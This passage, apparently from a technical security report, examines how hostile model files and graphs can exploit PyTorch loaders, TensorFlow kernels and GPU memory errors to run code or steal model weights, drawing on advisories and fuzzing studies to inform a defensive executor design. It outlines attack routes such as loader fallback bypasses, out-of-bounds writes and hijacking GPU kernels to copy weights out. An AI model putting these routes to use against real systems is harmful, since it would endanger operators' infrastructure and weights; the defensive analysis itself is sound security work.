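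The restricted loader has failed at least twice. In April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) reported that a hostile file could run code even with the restricted loader on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, is rated critical and affects PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1. Ji'an Zhou found it and gave a talk about it with a colleague from Alibaba Cloud.

Accounts of the cause differ. Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), a summary of the talk, traces the problem to TorchScript, an older PyTorch format that saves a model as a small program. The loader handled TorchScript files separately, and they could use more than 2,000 built-in operations, including one that could write files and another that could read them. That would make it the same kind of weakness as TensorAbuse. But when the maintainers of Fedora Linux adapted the fix for PyTorch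 2.5.1, they tested that the restricted loader refuses files in an old .tar format. Digregorio and colleagues' 2026 tests fit the TorchScript account better, because their attack took effect when the model ran, not when it loaded.

The second failure, CVE-2026-24747, was a memory error. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), the loader didn't properly check the pickle's instructions, so a crafted file could apply an instruction meant for a dictionary to another kind of object and corrupt memory. The loader also didn't check that the number of elements a file declared matched the data it contained. An attacker might have been able to use the error to run code. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.10.0, in January 2026. Zhou found this error too, which suggests that few other people were looking for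 flaws in the loader.

PyTorch's newer .pt2 files, which hold an exported graph and its weights, may have a more basic problem. *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), from PyPA, the group that maintains Python's packaging tools, reports unsafe loading of these files in PyTorch 2.10.0. A working attack was public by March 2026, and PyTorch's developers had not yet responded. *PyTorch Export Serialize Fallback RCE (Incomplete Fix Bypass)*, an anonymous report on Hugging Face, gives a likely mechanism. PyTorch first tries the restricted loader, and if that fails, it loads the same data again without restrictions, so an attacker only has to make the first attempt fail. *PyTorch PT2 Archive RCE via weights_only=False (Post-fix Bypass)*, by the same author, describes a second route that uses the unrestricted loader from the start.

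The anonymous author says both problems remain in version 2.12.0, from May 2026. These reports are weaker evidence than the official advisories, but anyone with the source code can check them. A laboratory should do so before it accepts a .pt2 file from a machine it doesn't trust. Some .pt2 files contain compiled machine code, and for those the choice of loader would hardly matter.

### Accepting only arithmetic

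A laboratory can avoid most of these problems by accepting only a short list of purely arithmetic operations, in a format too simple to express anything else. It might design the format itself. A message would contain a list of operation numbers, some integer settings, and references to inputs or earlier results. It would have no room for a file name, a function name or a Python object. The toy graph would look something like this:

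```
0: MATMUL  input 0,  weight 0
1: ADD     result 0, weight 1
2: INDEX   result 1, input 1
```

The sender refers to each weight by a number, such as "weight 0", and the executor maps that number to a tensor. The sender never supplies the weights or says where they are. Researchers' own tensors would arrive as plain blocks of numbers, each with a data type and a shape.

Before anything runs, a small parser checks that every operation is on the list and that every reference points to something that already exists. It also checks that the size implied by each shape matches the number of bytes that arrived, the kind of check that PyTorch's restricted loader lacked. If any check fails, the parser rejects the whole message, and no other loader tries to read it. If they all pass, the parser builds the framework's graph itself, so the framework never reads the attacker's file. A parser like this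 might need only a few hundred lines of Rust, which people can review by hand.

A list of permitted operations is much safer than a list of forbidden ones, because someone has to discover that an operation is dangerous before forbidding it. For example, a TensorFlow printing operation can write files, but a list of permitted operations would exclude it until a person added it, ideally after reading its code. The list has to name individual operations, since Keras's developers trusted whole modules and the researchers found what they needed inside them. ONNX and XLA already have fixed sets of operations, but a laboratory would also have to disable ONNX's references to external data files and XLA's "custom calls" to outside code.

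Reviewing such a list is manageable. If an engineer needed two hours to work out what each operation can reach outside its own tensors, 100 operations would take 200 hours, or about five weeks. Reviewing all 1,083 persistent interfaces in TensorFlow 2.15.0 would take more than a year.

But the permitted operations still run in native kernels, mostly written in C++ or GPU code, that can access the memory holding the weights. The list limits which kernels a graph can call but doesn't make those kernels correct. A hundred operations, each with ten data types and separate versions for CPU and GPU, could give an attacker up to 2,000 kernels to try. It is much easier to show that a kernel opens no files than to show that it stays inside its arrays for every shape and value. The list also doesn't stop an attacker from using valid arithmetic in a graph to work out the weights, which took nine requests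 with the toy model.

INDEX would have to be on the list, because a language model begins by looking up a row of numbers for each token. The toy model's out-of-bounds read also used INDEX. The parser can reject a bad position i that arrives with the message, but if the graph calculates i while it is running, only the kernel, or code that runs just before it, can check the value.

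## TensorFlow's kernels and their security advisories

TensorFlow's developers write such checks by hand for each operation. A typical kernel is a C++ function that receives some tensors, reads their shapes and contents, and fills an output tensor. The rules for valid input are often specific to one operation. UnbatchGrad, for example, needs one input to be a single number and another to hold three elements for every row. TensorFlow's shared code doesn't enforce these rules, so the kernel's author has to write a test for each one. If the author forgets a test, the gap can go unnoticed until someone sends invalid input.

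The four examples below come from GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* and from TensorFlow's own list of advisories. The developers have fixed all four.

| What needs checking | Operation | Bad input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank (number of dimensions) | UnbatchGrad | A list where the kernel needs a single number | CHECK failure |
| Size | DynamicStitch | A list of positions whose shape doesn't match the data | Out-of-bounds read |
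| Index | Candidate samplers | A class number above the stated maximum | Out-of-bounds read |
| Type | SparseCross | Elements of an unexpected data type | CHECK failure |

A kernel can also fail on valid input. TensorFlow Lite, the phone runtime now called LiteRT, had a three-dimensional convolution kernel that advanced through its output by the number of input channels instead of the number of output channels. When these numbers differed, the kernel gave wrong results and could write past the end of its buffer. Stricter input checks wouldn't have prevented this bug.

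### Checks that never run

TensorFlow runs some of its checks in the shape inference code instead of the kernels, so it can reject a bad graph before it reserves any memory. In the toy model, shape inference can reject an x with three numbers because W has only two rows.

But TensorFlow also has an eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the Python code calls it. Eager mode has been the default since version 2, and it skips the shape inference functions and any checks inside them. In the security policy, TensorFlow's developers rate the danger as low, because an attacker who controls the model can already run code. They also advise against serving models in eager mode. Still, after fixing a CHECK failure in the TensorListScatter operation, they had to fix another instance of it in eager mode.

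An executor that accepts whole graphs would normally run shape inference, so it would keep these checks. But shape inference usually doesn't have access to values that the graph computes at run time, such as a lookup index, so the checks can't cover everything.

C++ programmers often write checks that run only in debugging builds, and the compiler leaves them out of the released version so that it runs faster. TensorFlow calls these checks DCHECKs. GCVE's *Heap OOB and null pointer dereference in `RaggedTensorToTensor`* (2021) describes a kernel that checked whether one of its inputs was empty but not the others. Several DCHECKs guarded against the resulting out-of-bounds access, but the released version left them out. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in TensorFlow* (2023) reports the same mistake in the code that works out data types, where an attacker could choose an index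 beyond the end of a list and read other memory. This makes manual review less reliable, because a reviewer can see a bounds check without noticing that it is a DCHECK.

### A shape too large to count

The number of elements in a tensor is the product of its dimensions. TensorFlow stores that number as a signed 64-bit integer, which can hold values up to 2^63 − 1, or about 9.2 quintillion. When a processor multiplies two such integers, it usually keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the result.

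Suppose a graph declares a tensor of shape (2^32, 2^32). Each dimension fits in a 64-bit integer, but their product, 2^64, does not. Its lowest 64 bits are all zeros, so the program calculates that the tensor has 0 elements. If no check catches the overflow, the allocator reserves no memory, but a kernel that loops over the dimensions still runs 2^32 steps along each one, so its first write is out of bounds.

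Rejecting empty tensors wouldn't solve the problem, because the element count can also overflow to a nonzero value. A tensor of shape (3, 6148914691236517206) has 2^64 + 2 elements, which wraps around to 2 in 64-bit arithmetic.

A program can detect the overflow by dividing the product by one of the dimensions and checking that the result equals the other. Here 0 divided by 2^32 is 0, not 2^32, so the multiplication must have overflowed. TensorFlow's MultiplyWithoutOverflow function multiplies sizes safely and returns a negative number when the product is too large. According to CIRCL's *Crashes due to overflow and `CHECK`-fail in ops with large tensor shapes* (2021), most of TensorFlow's code responds to the negative number with a CHECK failure, which stops the whole process. Newer functions return an error instead, so the executor can reject one graph and continue with the others.

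The developers fixed this by replacing the old function, AddDim, with a newer one, AddDimWithStatus, in the many places where an attacker could reach it. Launchpad's *CVE 2021-41195* describes the fault in the segment operations, which combine elements of the same group. A very large group number made the output shape overflow on both CPUs and GPUs.

These failures interrupt work but don't expose any weights. Kernels that multiply the sizes themselves, sometimes with only 32 bits, are more dangerous. GitLab lists an overflow, fixed in version 2.12, that occurred when frames × height × width × channels reached 2^31, or 2,147,483,648. A Full HD screen recording reaches that limit at 346 frames (346 × 1,080 × 1,920 × 3 = 2,152,396,800). That is less than 12 seconds at 30 frames per second, so an honest user could have triggered the overflow by accident.

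### An unchecked list of row boundaries

RaggedBincount counts how often each value occurs in each row of a ragged tensor, a tensor whose rows have different lengths. TensorFlow stores the rows end to end in one list, `values`, and their boundaries in another, `splits`. If `values` is [5, 2, 5, 1] and `splits` is [0, 3, 4], the first row is [5, 2, 5] and the second is [1]. The output is a table with one row of counts for each row of the tensor.

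This is the old kernel's main loop, simplified from the code in Vulners' *Heap out of bounds write in `RaggedBinCount`* (2021):

```
row = 0
for i = 0 to (number of values - 1):
    while i >= splits[row]:
        row = row + 1
    add 1 to out[row - 1][values[i]]
```

The kernel works when the boundaries are valid. At i = 0, the inner loop raises `row` to 1 because splits[0] is 0, and stops there because splits[1] is 3. The kernel then adds the count to out[0], the first row of the output. The counts for the next two values also go there. At i = 3, the inner loop raises `row` to 2, and the last count goes to out[1].

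But the kernel never checked that the boundaries were valid. In the advisory TFSA-2021-002, `splits` is [7, 8]. Since 0 is less than 7, the inner loop doesn't run, `row` stays at 0, and the kernel writes to out[−1]. That row doesn't exist, so the write goes to memory just before the output buffer, as NVD's *CVE-2021-29514 Detail* explains.

TFSA-2021-001 describes an out-of-bounds read in the same loop. When `splits` contains only a 0, the inner loop raises `row` to 1 and then looks up `splits[1]`, which NVD's *CVE-2021-29512 Detail* identifies as a read beyond the end of the list. The loop keeps reading until it finds a number greater than `i`, so the contents of unrelated memory determine where the kernel writes next.

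Checking before the loop that the first boundary is 0 and the last equals the number of values would prevent both errors. The first check guarantees that `row` is at least 1 when the kernel writes. The second guarantees that the inner loop stops by the last boundary, because `i` is always smaller than the number of values. TensorFlow's developers fixed both flaws with a single patch, in version 2.5.0 and in updates to the two previous versions.

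OSV's *CVE-2021-29512* (2021) rates the out-of-bounds read 7.8 out of 10 (high), while ecosyste.ms, which republishes GitHub's advisories, rates it 2.5 (low). The first score is based on an attacker being able to read and change everything in the process, and the second on a minor interruption. For a laboratory that runs strangers' graphs next to its weights, the higher score is the more sensible starting point.

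### What the 432 advisories describe

TensorFlow's developers published 432 numbered advisories between 2018 and 2023. The table below sorts them by the effect given in each title. An advisory counts as a memory error if its title mentions an out-of-bounds access, a buffer overflow, the use of freed memory, or memory that an attacker could corrupt or read, even if it also mentions a crash. Division by zero includes "floating point exceptions", which usually mean the same thing. A null pointer is an address of zero, which a program gets when the object it looks up doesn't exist.

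| Year | Memory error | CHECK failure | Division by zero | Null pointer | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 34 |
| 2021 | 59 | 16 | 46 | 31 | 48 | 200 |
| 2022 | 24 | 60 | 7 | 8 | 71 | 170 |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| All | 107 | 77 | 58 | 47 | 143 | 432 |

The "other" column is large because many titles mention only a crash, an integer overflow or missing validation. Someone else sorting the same titles might move a few between the first and last columns.

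The titles also show where the flaws were. TensorFlow Lite appears in 55 of them and shape inference in 8. Between 25 and 30 concern code that imports a graph or rewrites it for speed. Most of the other 340 or so concern kernels, and a few concern image decoders, Python bindings and command-line tools.

A laboratory can leave TensorFlow Lite out of its executor, but the code that handles graphs is harder to avoid. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 752* describes flaws in the step that converts a saved graph into a newer internal format. The converter didn't check several of its assumptions about the graph, so a malformed graph could crash it and in some cases make it read or write out of bounds. The developers found these flaws by fuzzing and warned that there might be more. Permitting only a few operations doesn't remove this kind of flaw, because the conversion happens before any kernel runs.

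Such a list would remove many of the kernel flaws. Many of the advisories concern operations that a language model may never need, such as those on ragged, sparse or low-precision tensors, and specialised ones for decision trees and audio. But the advisories also describe memory errors in operations that researchers couldn't do much without. These include some operations that combine two tensors element by element, as well as Transpose, which swaps a tensor's dimensions, and ResourceGather, which looks up rows by index.

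### Crashes and leaks

A CHECK failure or a division by zero stops the process without revealing anything. Dereferencing a null pointer normally does the same, because operating systems leave the memory around address zero unused. These three types of bug make up 182 of the 432 advisories, or 42%.

Some of the memory errors give the attacker data directly. stack.watch describes a 2020 flaw in StringNGrams, an operation that joins neighbouring pieces of text. When given bad row boundaries, it returned strings that continued into the program's memory. The extra bytes could include code addresses, which help an attacker get past a common defence that loads programs at random places in memory.

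CIRCL's *CVE-2021-37679 (GCVE-0-2021-37679)* describes another leak, in the code that builds ragged tensors. Two results should have been identical, but the last row of one contained data from the heap, the memory a running program uses for its tensors and other objects. Weights loaded into main memory are normally on the heap too. In both cases the leaked bytes came out in an ordinary result, with no crash to alert anyone and no need for an unusual system call.

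Sorting advisories by title undercounts memory errors. The advisory *Incomplete validation of shapes in multiple TF ops* is in the "other" column because its title mentions no memory error, but according to Vulners' entry for it, the missing checks could in some cases let a graph read and write heap memory. A single missing check can also have several effects. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-37639 (GCVE-0-2021-37639)* describes code for restoring saved tensors that picked an item from a list without checking the list's length. This gave a null pointer if the list was empty and an out-of-bounds read if it was too short.

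Probably between 107 and 250 advisories therefore concern flaws that could expose or corrupt memory. The upper figure is the total of the first and last columns, but the actual number must be below 250 because the last column also includes a few other kinds of problem, such as an infinite loop and code injection in a command-line tool.

### Who found them, and why they come back

Researchers at two Chinese companies found more than half of the 432. The advisories credit 154 to Qihoo 360, a security company, and about 90 to Baidu, a search and AI company. TensorFlow's own developers found about 55, and a group at Brown University found at least 42, all in 2022. *IvySyn* (Christou, 2023) describes the fuzzing tool that the Brown group built.

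The number of advisories each year mostly follows how many flaws these few teams reported. Version 2.5.0 fixed 108 of the numbered flaws, 100 of which Qihoo 360 and Baidu had reported. Advisories rose from 2 in 2019 to 200 in 2021, but TensorFlow's code is unlikely to have become a hundred times worse in that time. The mix of flaws may also depend on who is looking. CHECK failures rose from 8% of advisories in 2021 to 35% in 2022, when the Brown group was reporting many crashes, while memory errors fell from 30% to 14%. The worst flaws could have been running out, or the new tools could have been better at finding crashes.

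*AIModel-Mutator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a Black Hat summary of a talk by the Baidu team, gives some support to the second explanation. The team found that calling operations one at a time with odd inputs missed flaws deep inside complicated code, so they altered whole models instead. Their listed contributors include Yakun Zhang and Ying Wang, whose names appear on dozens of the advisories.

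The same operations also appear in advisories repeatedly. Seven advisories between 2020 and 2022 concern SparseCountSparseOutput, which counts values much as RaggedBincount does. They cover three crashes (one from bad boundaries), two buffer overflows (one from bad indices), an out-of-bounds read and an integer overflow. RaggedBincount had another advisory in 2022, for a new crash, a year after the patch for its boundaries.

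One reason is that each kernel does its own checking. A patch usually adds the test that would have stopped the reported input, and the next searcher tries a different input. Copied code is another reason, and the advisories show that both the searchers and TensorFlow's developers looked for it. Several entries from 2020 credit "variant analysis", the search for copies of a known mistake.

A more lasting remedy is to use shared code that makes the mistake impossible. For ragged tensors, that would mean a single type that validates its boundaries when created, so that no kernel could receive invalid ones. AddDimWithStatus is a small step in this direction, but it helps only where programmers remember to use it.

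### A narrower definition of a vulnerability

TensorFlow's developers no longer treat most of these flaws as security problems. Any bug that made TensorFlow crash or access memory it didn't own used to count as a vulnerability, and the developers gave the example of a matrix multiplication that let an attacker run code. This definition was in their policy by November 2019, and it explains why so many of the advisories describe only crashes.

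TensorFlow's current policy treats memory corruption in an operation as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". A reporter has to demonstrate an attack on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under this rule, RaggedBincount's write to row −1 would count as a security issue only if an ordinary published model used the operation and let a user's input set the boundaries.

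The policy also doesn't count it as a vulnerability if one model brings down a whole server. It likewise excludes failures to isolate people who run graphs on the same TensorFlow service, because isolating them is the operator's responsibility. This second exclusion would apply to a laboratory where many researchers share one executor.

The new wording probably dates from 2023 and was in place by May 2024, when another site stored a copy of TensorFlow's policy that contained it. Advisories from early 2023 still include divisions by zero that could only cause a crash, so the old definition seems to have applied until then. By August 2023, a developer had advised the Keras team on GitHub to send security reports to Google's Bug Hunters website, as TensorFlow did. The current policy gives the same instruction, whereas the earlier one gave an email address.

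The numbered advisories stop at about the same time, with TFSA-2023-020. The developers fixed that year's flaws in version 2.12, in March 2023. People outside the project can still add flaws to the public CVE database, and a few have. stack.watch's *Tensorflow Google Tensorflow Open source machine learning / AI library* lists a crash in an operation called upper_bound, published in July 2024 although the fix was due in version 2.13. It also lists a crash in TensorFlow's model server, from May 2025, and an operation that gave random results after compilation, from September 2025. There are far fewer entries from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 or 2022.

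### What the drop in advisories means

The fall from 170 advisories in 2022 to almost none is weak evidence that the kernels became safer. The developers changed what counts as a vulnerability, so a flaw that would have had its own advisory in 2022 may now be handled as an ordinary bug or fixed without an announcement. Reporting also became much harder. Under the old policy, a researcher could submit a few lines of Python that crashed a kernel, and a fuzzing tool can produce hundreds of those. Now the researcher must find a published model that contains the operation and build a working attack on it.

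Rewards may also have influenced where people looked for bugs. The rules of Google's reward programme for open-source software list memory corruption in file parsers and network code as examples of what it covers. Someone who wants to be paid has good reason to check that code before kernels that only a hostile graph can reach.

There are reasons to think the code did improve. The developers fixed hundreds of flaws, and in the 2022 talk *Enhancing TensorFlow Security*, one of them, mihaimaruseac, discussed how they use fuzzing and automatic code changes to find and remove more. Nearly all of the published examples would probably fail on a current version, but trying them tests only the flaws that people have already reported. Running new fuzzing tools on current versions to see whether they still find the same kinds of flaw would be more informative.

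Dates in flaw databases can also make old flaws look new. The graph-import flaws in PYSEC-2026-752 have a 2026 number, but TensorFlow's developers fixed them in version 2.8, and their own advisory is from 2022. A laboratory that counted new entries per year would mistake these flaws for a recent discovery.

### The maintainers' case

TensorFlow's developers never offered it as a barrier against hostile graphs, which is a good answer to the charge that they defined the problem away. The earlier policy told users to "always" run untrusted models in a sandbox and stated that TensorFlow is not one itself. It compared a graph to a Python program: a careful programmer can write a safe one, but nobody expects the Python interpreter to make a stranger's program harmless.

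Seen this way, most of the 432 advisories described attacks that gained the attacker nothing. Someone who can submit any graph to an ordinary TensorFlow process can already read files with ReadFile and write them with WriteFile, so they don't need to corrupt memory through RaggedBincount. Yet every advisory took up the developers' time, and they often had to copy the fix into three older versions. The long list of advisories may also have harmed users by leading them to think that a fully patched TensorFlow was safe to use on untrusted graphs.

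Under the new definition, the developers focus their effort on the cases that affect most users, who run trusted models on untrusted data. GitLab lists a report of such a case from before the numbered advisories ended or soon after. The reporter built a one-layer model that a company might deploy and crashed it with an input that had a dimension of zero. This caused only a CHECK failure, but the attacker needed no control over the graph.

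This reasoning doesn't apply to a laboratory that has removed the file and network operations. An attacker there can't use ReadFile instead of exploiting a kernel flaw, and the flaw may be the only way to reach memory that the permitted operations would never return. The earlier policy addressed this arrangement, accepting that allowing "only a few safe Ops" could work in theory but still recommending a sandbox.

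CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of software flaws, advises people who run old versions of Keras in a sandbox to keep anything valuable out of the program's reach. An executor can't follow that advice, because the weights have to be inside the sandbox with it.

A laboratory that still wanted to use TensorFlow's kernels would have to do the work that the maintainers have given up. Without advisories, its engineers would have to read the ordinary changes to every kernel on their list and judge which changes fix memory errors. The attacker can read the same changes, and each fix shows where the flaw is in any executor that hasn't been updated.

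## What fuzzing still finds on CPUs and GPUs

Engineers and attackers can both search for remaining kernel flaws with a fuzzer, a program that runs other code on huge numbers of unusual inputs until something fails. Between 2022 and 2026, five research groups fuzzed TensorFlow, PyTorch or the Nvidia software beneath them, and all five found previously unreported flaws.

### How a fuzzer tests a kernel

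Fuzzers that feed random bytes to a program work well on image decoders and poorly on kernels. A kernel expects tensors of particular types and ranks, so random bytes rarely get past its first checks. IvySyn, the tool that Christou built with others at Brown University, deals with this in five steps:

1. It finds the native functions. TensorFlow's kernels are C++ classes derived from one shared class, and PyTorch lists its native functions in a single file, so a script can collect them. IvySyn renames each function and puts a wrapper in its place.
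2. It runs the frameworks' own tests. When a test calls a kernel, the wrapper takes over, with everything around the kernel already set up correctly.
3. It replaces the arguments with awkward ones of the same type, such as tensors with empty or random dimensions, tensors with up to 15 dimensions, zeros, and very large positive or negative numbers.
4. It watches for crashes and keeps a record of the input that caused each one.
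5. It writes a short Python program that sends the same input through the public interface.

The last step shows whether a user could trigger the crash, since code outside the kernel may reject the input first. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) compares fuzzing GPU kernels in isolation with fuzzing whole programs. On nine open-source programs, fuzzing kernels in isolation found 6 of 14 GPU bugs and raised 16 false alarms, while fuzzing whole programs found all 14 and raised none.

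### One kernel in six

The Brown group ran IvySyn on TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11 for up to 20 minutes per kernel, and 184 of the 1,159 kernels crashed. IvySyn reproduced 135 of those crashes from Python. The group sorted these by cause with AddressSanitizer, which detects bad accesses to CPU memory.

| | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels fuzzed | 412 | 747 |
| Kernels that crashed | 103 | 81 |
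| Crashes reproduced from Python | 86 | 49 |
| – Deliberate abort (CHECK failure) | 56 | 0 |
| – Arithmetic exception | 4 | 16 |
| – Null pointer | 18 | 10 |
| – Other bad memory access | 8 | 19 |
| – GPU crash, cause not analysed | 0 | 4 |

The crashes that threaten the weights are the 27 in the row for other bad memory accesses, a fifth of those reproduced. Of these, 22 are reads and 5 are writes. PyTorch had more of these crashes than TensorFlow but fewer overall, partly because it has no equivalent of TensorFlow's CHECK failures.

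One of the out-of-bounds writes in TensorFlow was in EditDistance, an operation that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into another. The kernel calculated a position in its output and checked that it wasn't too high, but didn't check whether it was negative. An attacker could therefore write to memory before the output, much as with RaggedBincount.

A PyTorch function called `_remove_batch_dim` gave the attacker even more control. It inserted a number from the caller into a list, at a position also set by the caller, and checked neither, so the attacker could choose both what to write and how far from the list to write it. Christou reports that the project led the two frameworks' developers to fix 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 39 of which received CVE numbers.

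IvySyn covered 412 of TensorFlow's 669 kernels. It skipped kernels that share data with other kernels, and it could fuzz only those that the developers' tests reached.

### Newer versions, newer tools

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) tested much newer versions, PyTorch 2.7.0 and TensorFlow 2.19.0. Its tool, FlashFuzz, uses libFuzzer, an established fuzzer that records which branches of the code each input reaches. LibFuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new branches and alters them further.

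libFuzzer produces only bytes, so every interface needs a small program that turns those bytes into valid arguments. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write these programs from the frameworks' documentation. It succeeded for 1,151 PyTorch interfaces and 662 TensorFlow ones. For a convolution, for example, such a program might use the first byte to choose a data type and then fix the number of dimensions at four, as the documentation requires.

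Eight hours of fuzzing per interface found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. By the time of the study, developers had fixed eight, seven in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow. Eight of the 42 were segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by invalid memory access and may or may not be exploitable. Fourteen were differences in behaviour between CPU and GPU. One of these was in BiasAdd, a common operation that adds a list of numbers to a tensor. Given a two-dimensional tensor and a particular layout setting, the GPU version aborted while the CPU version kept running.

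Qin and colleagues reported a crash only if they could reproduce it from Python. This rule suits ordinary users, but it may exclude flaws that matter to a laboratory. TensorFlow does some of its input checking only in Python, and an executor that receives a finished graph doesn't run that code. Some crashes the researchers discarded as false alarms could therefore be real flaws in such an executor.

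### Copying old bugs to new places

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents TransFuzz, a tool that automates the search for repeats of known bugs. TransFuzz used language models to extract three things from each of 7,466 past PyTorch bug reports: the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and a way to detect it. It then looked for functions that do similar work, and a model wrote a test for each.

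Many such tests are wrong, so further prompts check them. For example, one old bug made multiplication give different results for a × b and b × a. A model transferred the test for that bug to `fmod`, which calculates remainders, and the checking stage rejected it because the order of the numbers is supposed to matter in `fmod`. Even so, about 29% of the apparent wrong-behaviour bugs that passed the checks were false alarms.

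TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore. Of these, 48 were crashes and 31 were silent, which in this study means wrong behaviour without a crash, such as an incorrect gradient. Twelve of the 79 have CVE numbers, with severity scores no higher than 4.8 out of 10, so TransFuzz provides weaker evidence of exploitable flaws than IvySyn.

The low price of the search is more worrying than the severity of the bugs it found. Searching PyTorch with small models such as GPT-4o mini took 35,909 generated tests and cost $89. A state could repeat the search thousands of times with much stronger models. It could also start from previously fixed memory errors instead of wrong results.

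### A bad tensor from an ordinary user

An attacker doesn't always need to submit a graph. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, can accept a prompt as a tensor of embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside a model. A client could send a sparse tensor, which lists only the nonzero values and their positions. When vLLM expanded it into an ordinary tensor, PyTorch wrote each value at the stated position, even if it was outside the new tensor. This flaw, CVE-2025-62164, affected versions from 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1.

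PyTorch can check for out-of-bounds positions, but the check has been off by default since version 2.8.0, and vLLM didn't turn it on. The resulting out-of-bounds write could crash the server and might have let the client run code on it.

A laboratory that lets researchers send their own tensors has to guard against the same mistake. The simple message format described earlier would have rejected this tensor because that format does not support sparse tensors.

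### Memory errors on a GPU

A large model's weights usually sit in GPU memory, where a bad access is easier to miss. The hardware can catch an access to an unused address, but it doesn't check whether an address belongs to the array the kernel is supposed to use. Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, point out that an out-of-bounds access can go from one valid block of GPU memory to another without touching an unused address.

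Suppose an 80 GB GPU holds 60 GB of weights, all in the executor's own process. A kernel that reads a few gigabytes past the end of its array will probably reach weights, and the read will return them without a crash or an error message.

Small mistakes can also go unnoticed. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis give the example of a kernel that checks whether a position is at most n when it should check whether the position is less than n. The kernel then accesses one element too many, and an overrun that small doesn't cause a fault. AddressSanitizer misses the error because it checks only CPU memory.

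To test the tools meant to catch such errors, Singh and colleagues wrote 149 small GPU programs, each with one deliberate error. In 134 of them, the error had a visible effect when the program ran without protection, such as revealing or overwriting a planted value. Memcheck, the main memory checker in Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer, flagged 18 of the 144 programs they ran under it. The results were the same on three GPUs.

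The researchers designed the tests to expose blind spots, so the results don't mean memcheck misses seven out of eight errors in real kernels. It easily catches the off-by-one mistake above. But it did poorly when an access left one array and landed in another valid one, which is the case that matters most here. It flagged two of the ten such tests that used ordinary GPU memory reserved by the CPU. The study also found that data in this kind of memory stays readable after a program releases the memory, so a stray read could return data from an earlier calculation.

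*GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work showing that attackers can go beyond silent reads and take control of a GPU kernel. GPUs don't enforce the common CPU rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, so an out-of-bounds write can change a kernel's instructions. Each GPU thread also keeps return addresses in its own memory, which mark where to continue after a function ends, and an attacker who overwrites one can redirect the thread. Other studies cited by Singh and colleagues used GPU memory errors to corrupt the CPU's memory.

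An attacker who wants to steal weights may not need to reach the CPU, because a hijacked kernel can read the weights in its process's GPU memory and write them into a tensor that the executor will return as a result.

Some attacks on GPU memory don't rely on faulty code, so correct kernels don't prevent them. *GPUBreach* (2026), for example, concerns attacks that gain extra privileges on GPUs through Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows.

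The closed-source Nvidia libraries beneath the executor have bugs too. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, who work at Nvidia, fuzzed 14 GPU programs and found 43 new bugs, 19 of them in Nvidia's libraries. The 43 include 13 out-of-bounds accesses on the GPU and 12 reads of GPU memory that the program had never written to. At least eight of the library bugs were in image decoders, which an executor for language models could leave out. Maintainers have fixed 40 of the 43.

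### Solving for dangerous shapes

GPU-Fuzz, the tool that Li and colleagues built, looks for errors that occur only with unusual combinations of valid settings. It starts from the rules that each operation's settings must obey. For a convolution, which slides a small filter over an image, the main rule is

H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1.

H_in and H_out are the input and output heights, P is the padding added at each edge, D is the spacing between the filter's elements, K is the filter's height, and S is the stride, the distance the filter moves at each step. With H_in = 128, P = 1, D = 1, K = 5 and S = 1, the output height is 126.

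GPU-Fuzz uses a constraint solver called Z3 to find whole numbers that satisfy all of an operation's rules. Without added constraints, Z3 tends to return similar solutions each time, so after each solution GPU-Fuzz picks one setting, forbids the value just used (for example, a stride of 10), and runs the solver again. Because every solution satisfies the documented rules, the framework usually accepts it and passes it to the kernel. GPU-Fuzz runs each case under Compute Sanitizer. Two researchers took about a month to write 45 rules, covering 13 kinds of operation.

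The tool found 13 new bugs: seven in PyTorch 2.3.1, two in TensorFlow 2.20.0 and four in Baidu's PaddlePaddle 2.6.1. Seven were bad memory accesses. By the researchers' list, six of those (four writes and two reads) caused no immediate error. These silent errors make up slightly less than half of the 13 bugs, although the study's conclusion says they are most of them.

One PyTorch bug was in a transposed convolution, which enlarges its input. The solver produced an input 40,000 rows high and a stride of 200, so the output had about 8 million rows. PyTorch counted the elements with a 64-bit integer, then copied the count into a 32-bit one, which cut off the upper 32 bits. The GPU threads no longer matched the size of the output, and some wrote outside it.

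A laboratory could try to prevent such overflows by rejecting any tensor with 2^31 or more elements, but researchers would then have to split some legitimate calculations into smaller pieces. For example, a language model that scores each of the 131,072 tokens in its vocabulary at 16,384 positions in a text produces exactly 2^31 scores.

Twelve of the 13 bugs GPU-Fuzz found were in convolutions, pooling (which shrinks an image by combining neighbouring values) or padding. The other was in a matrix multiplication for sparse tensors. GPU-Fuzz also tested ordinary matrix multiplication, addition, common activation functions and concatenation, and found no new bugs in them. Text-only language models mostly use these operations, so a short list of permitted operations could have excluded all 13 bugs. Models that also process images may need convolutions.

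### Estimating how many flaws are left

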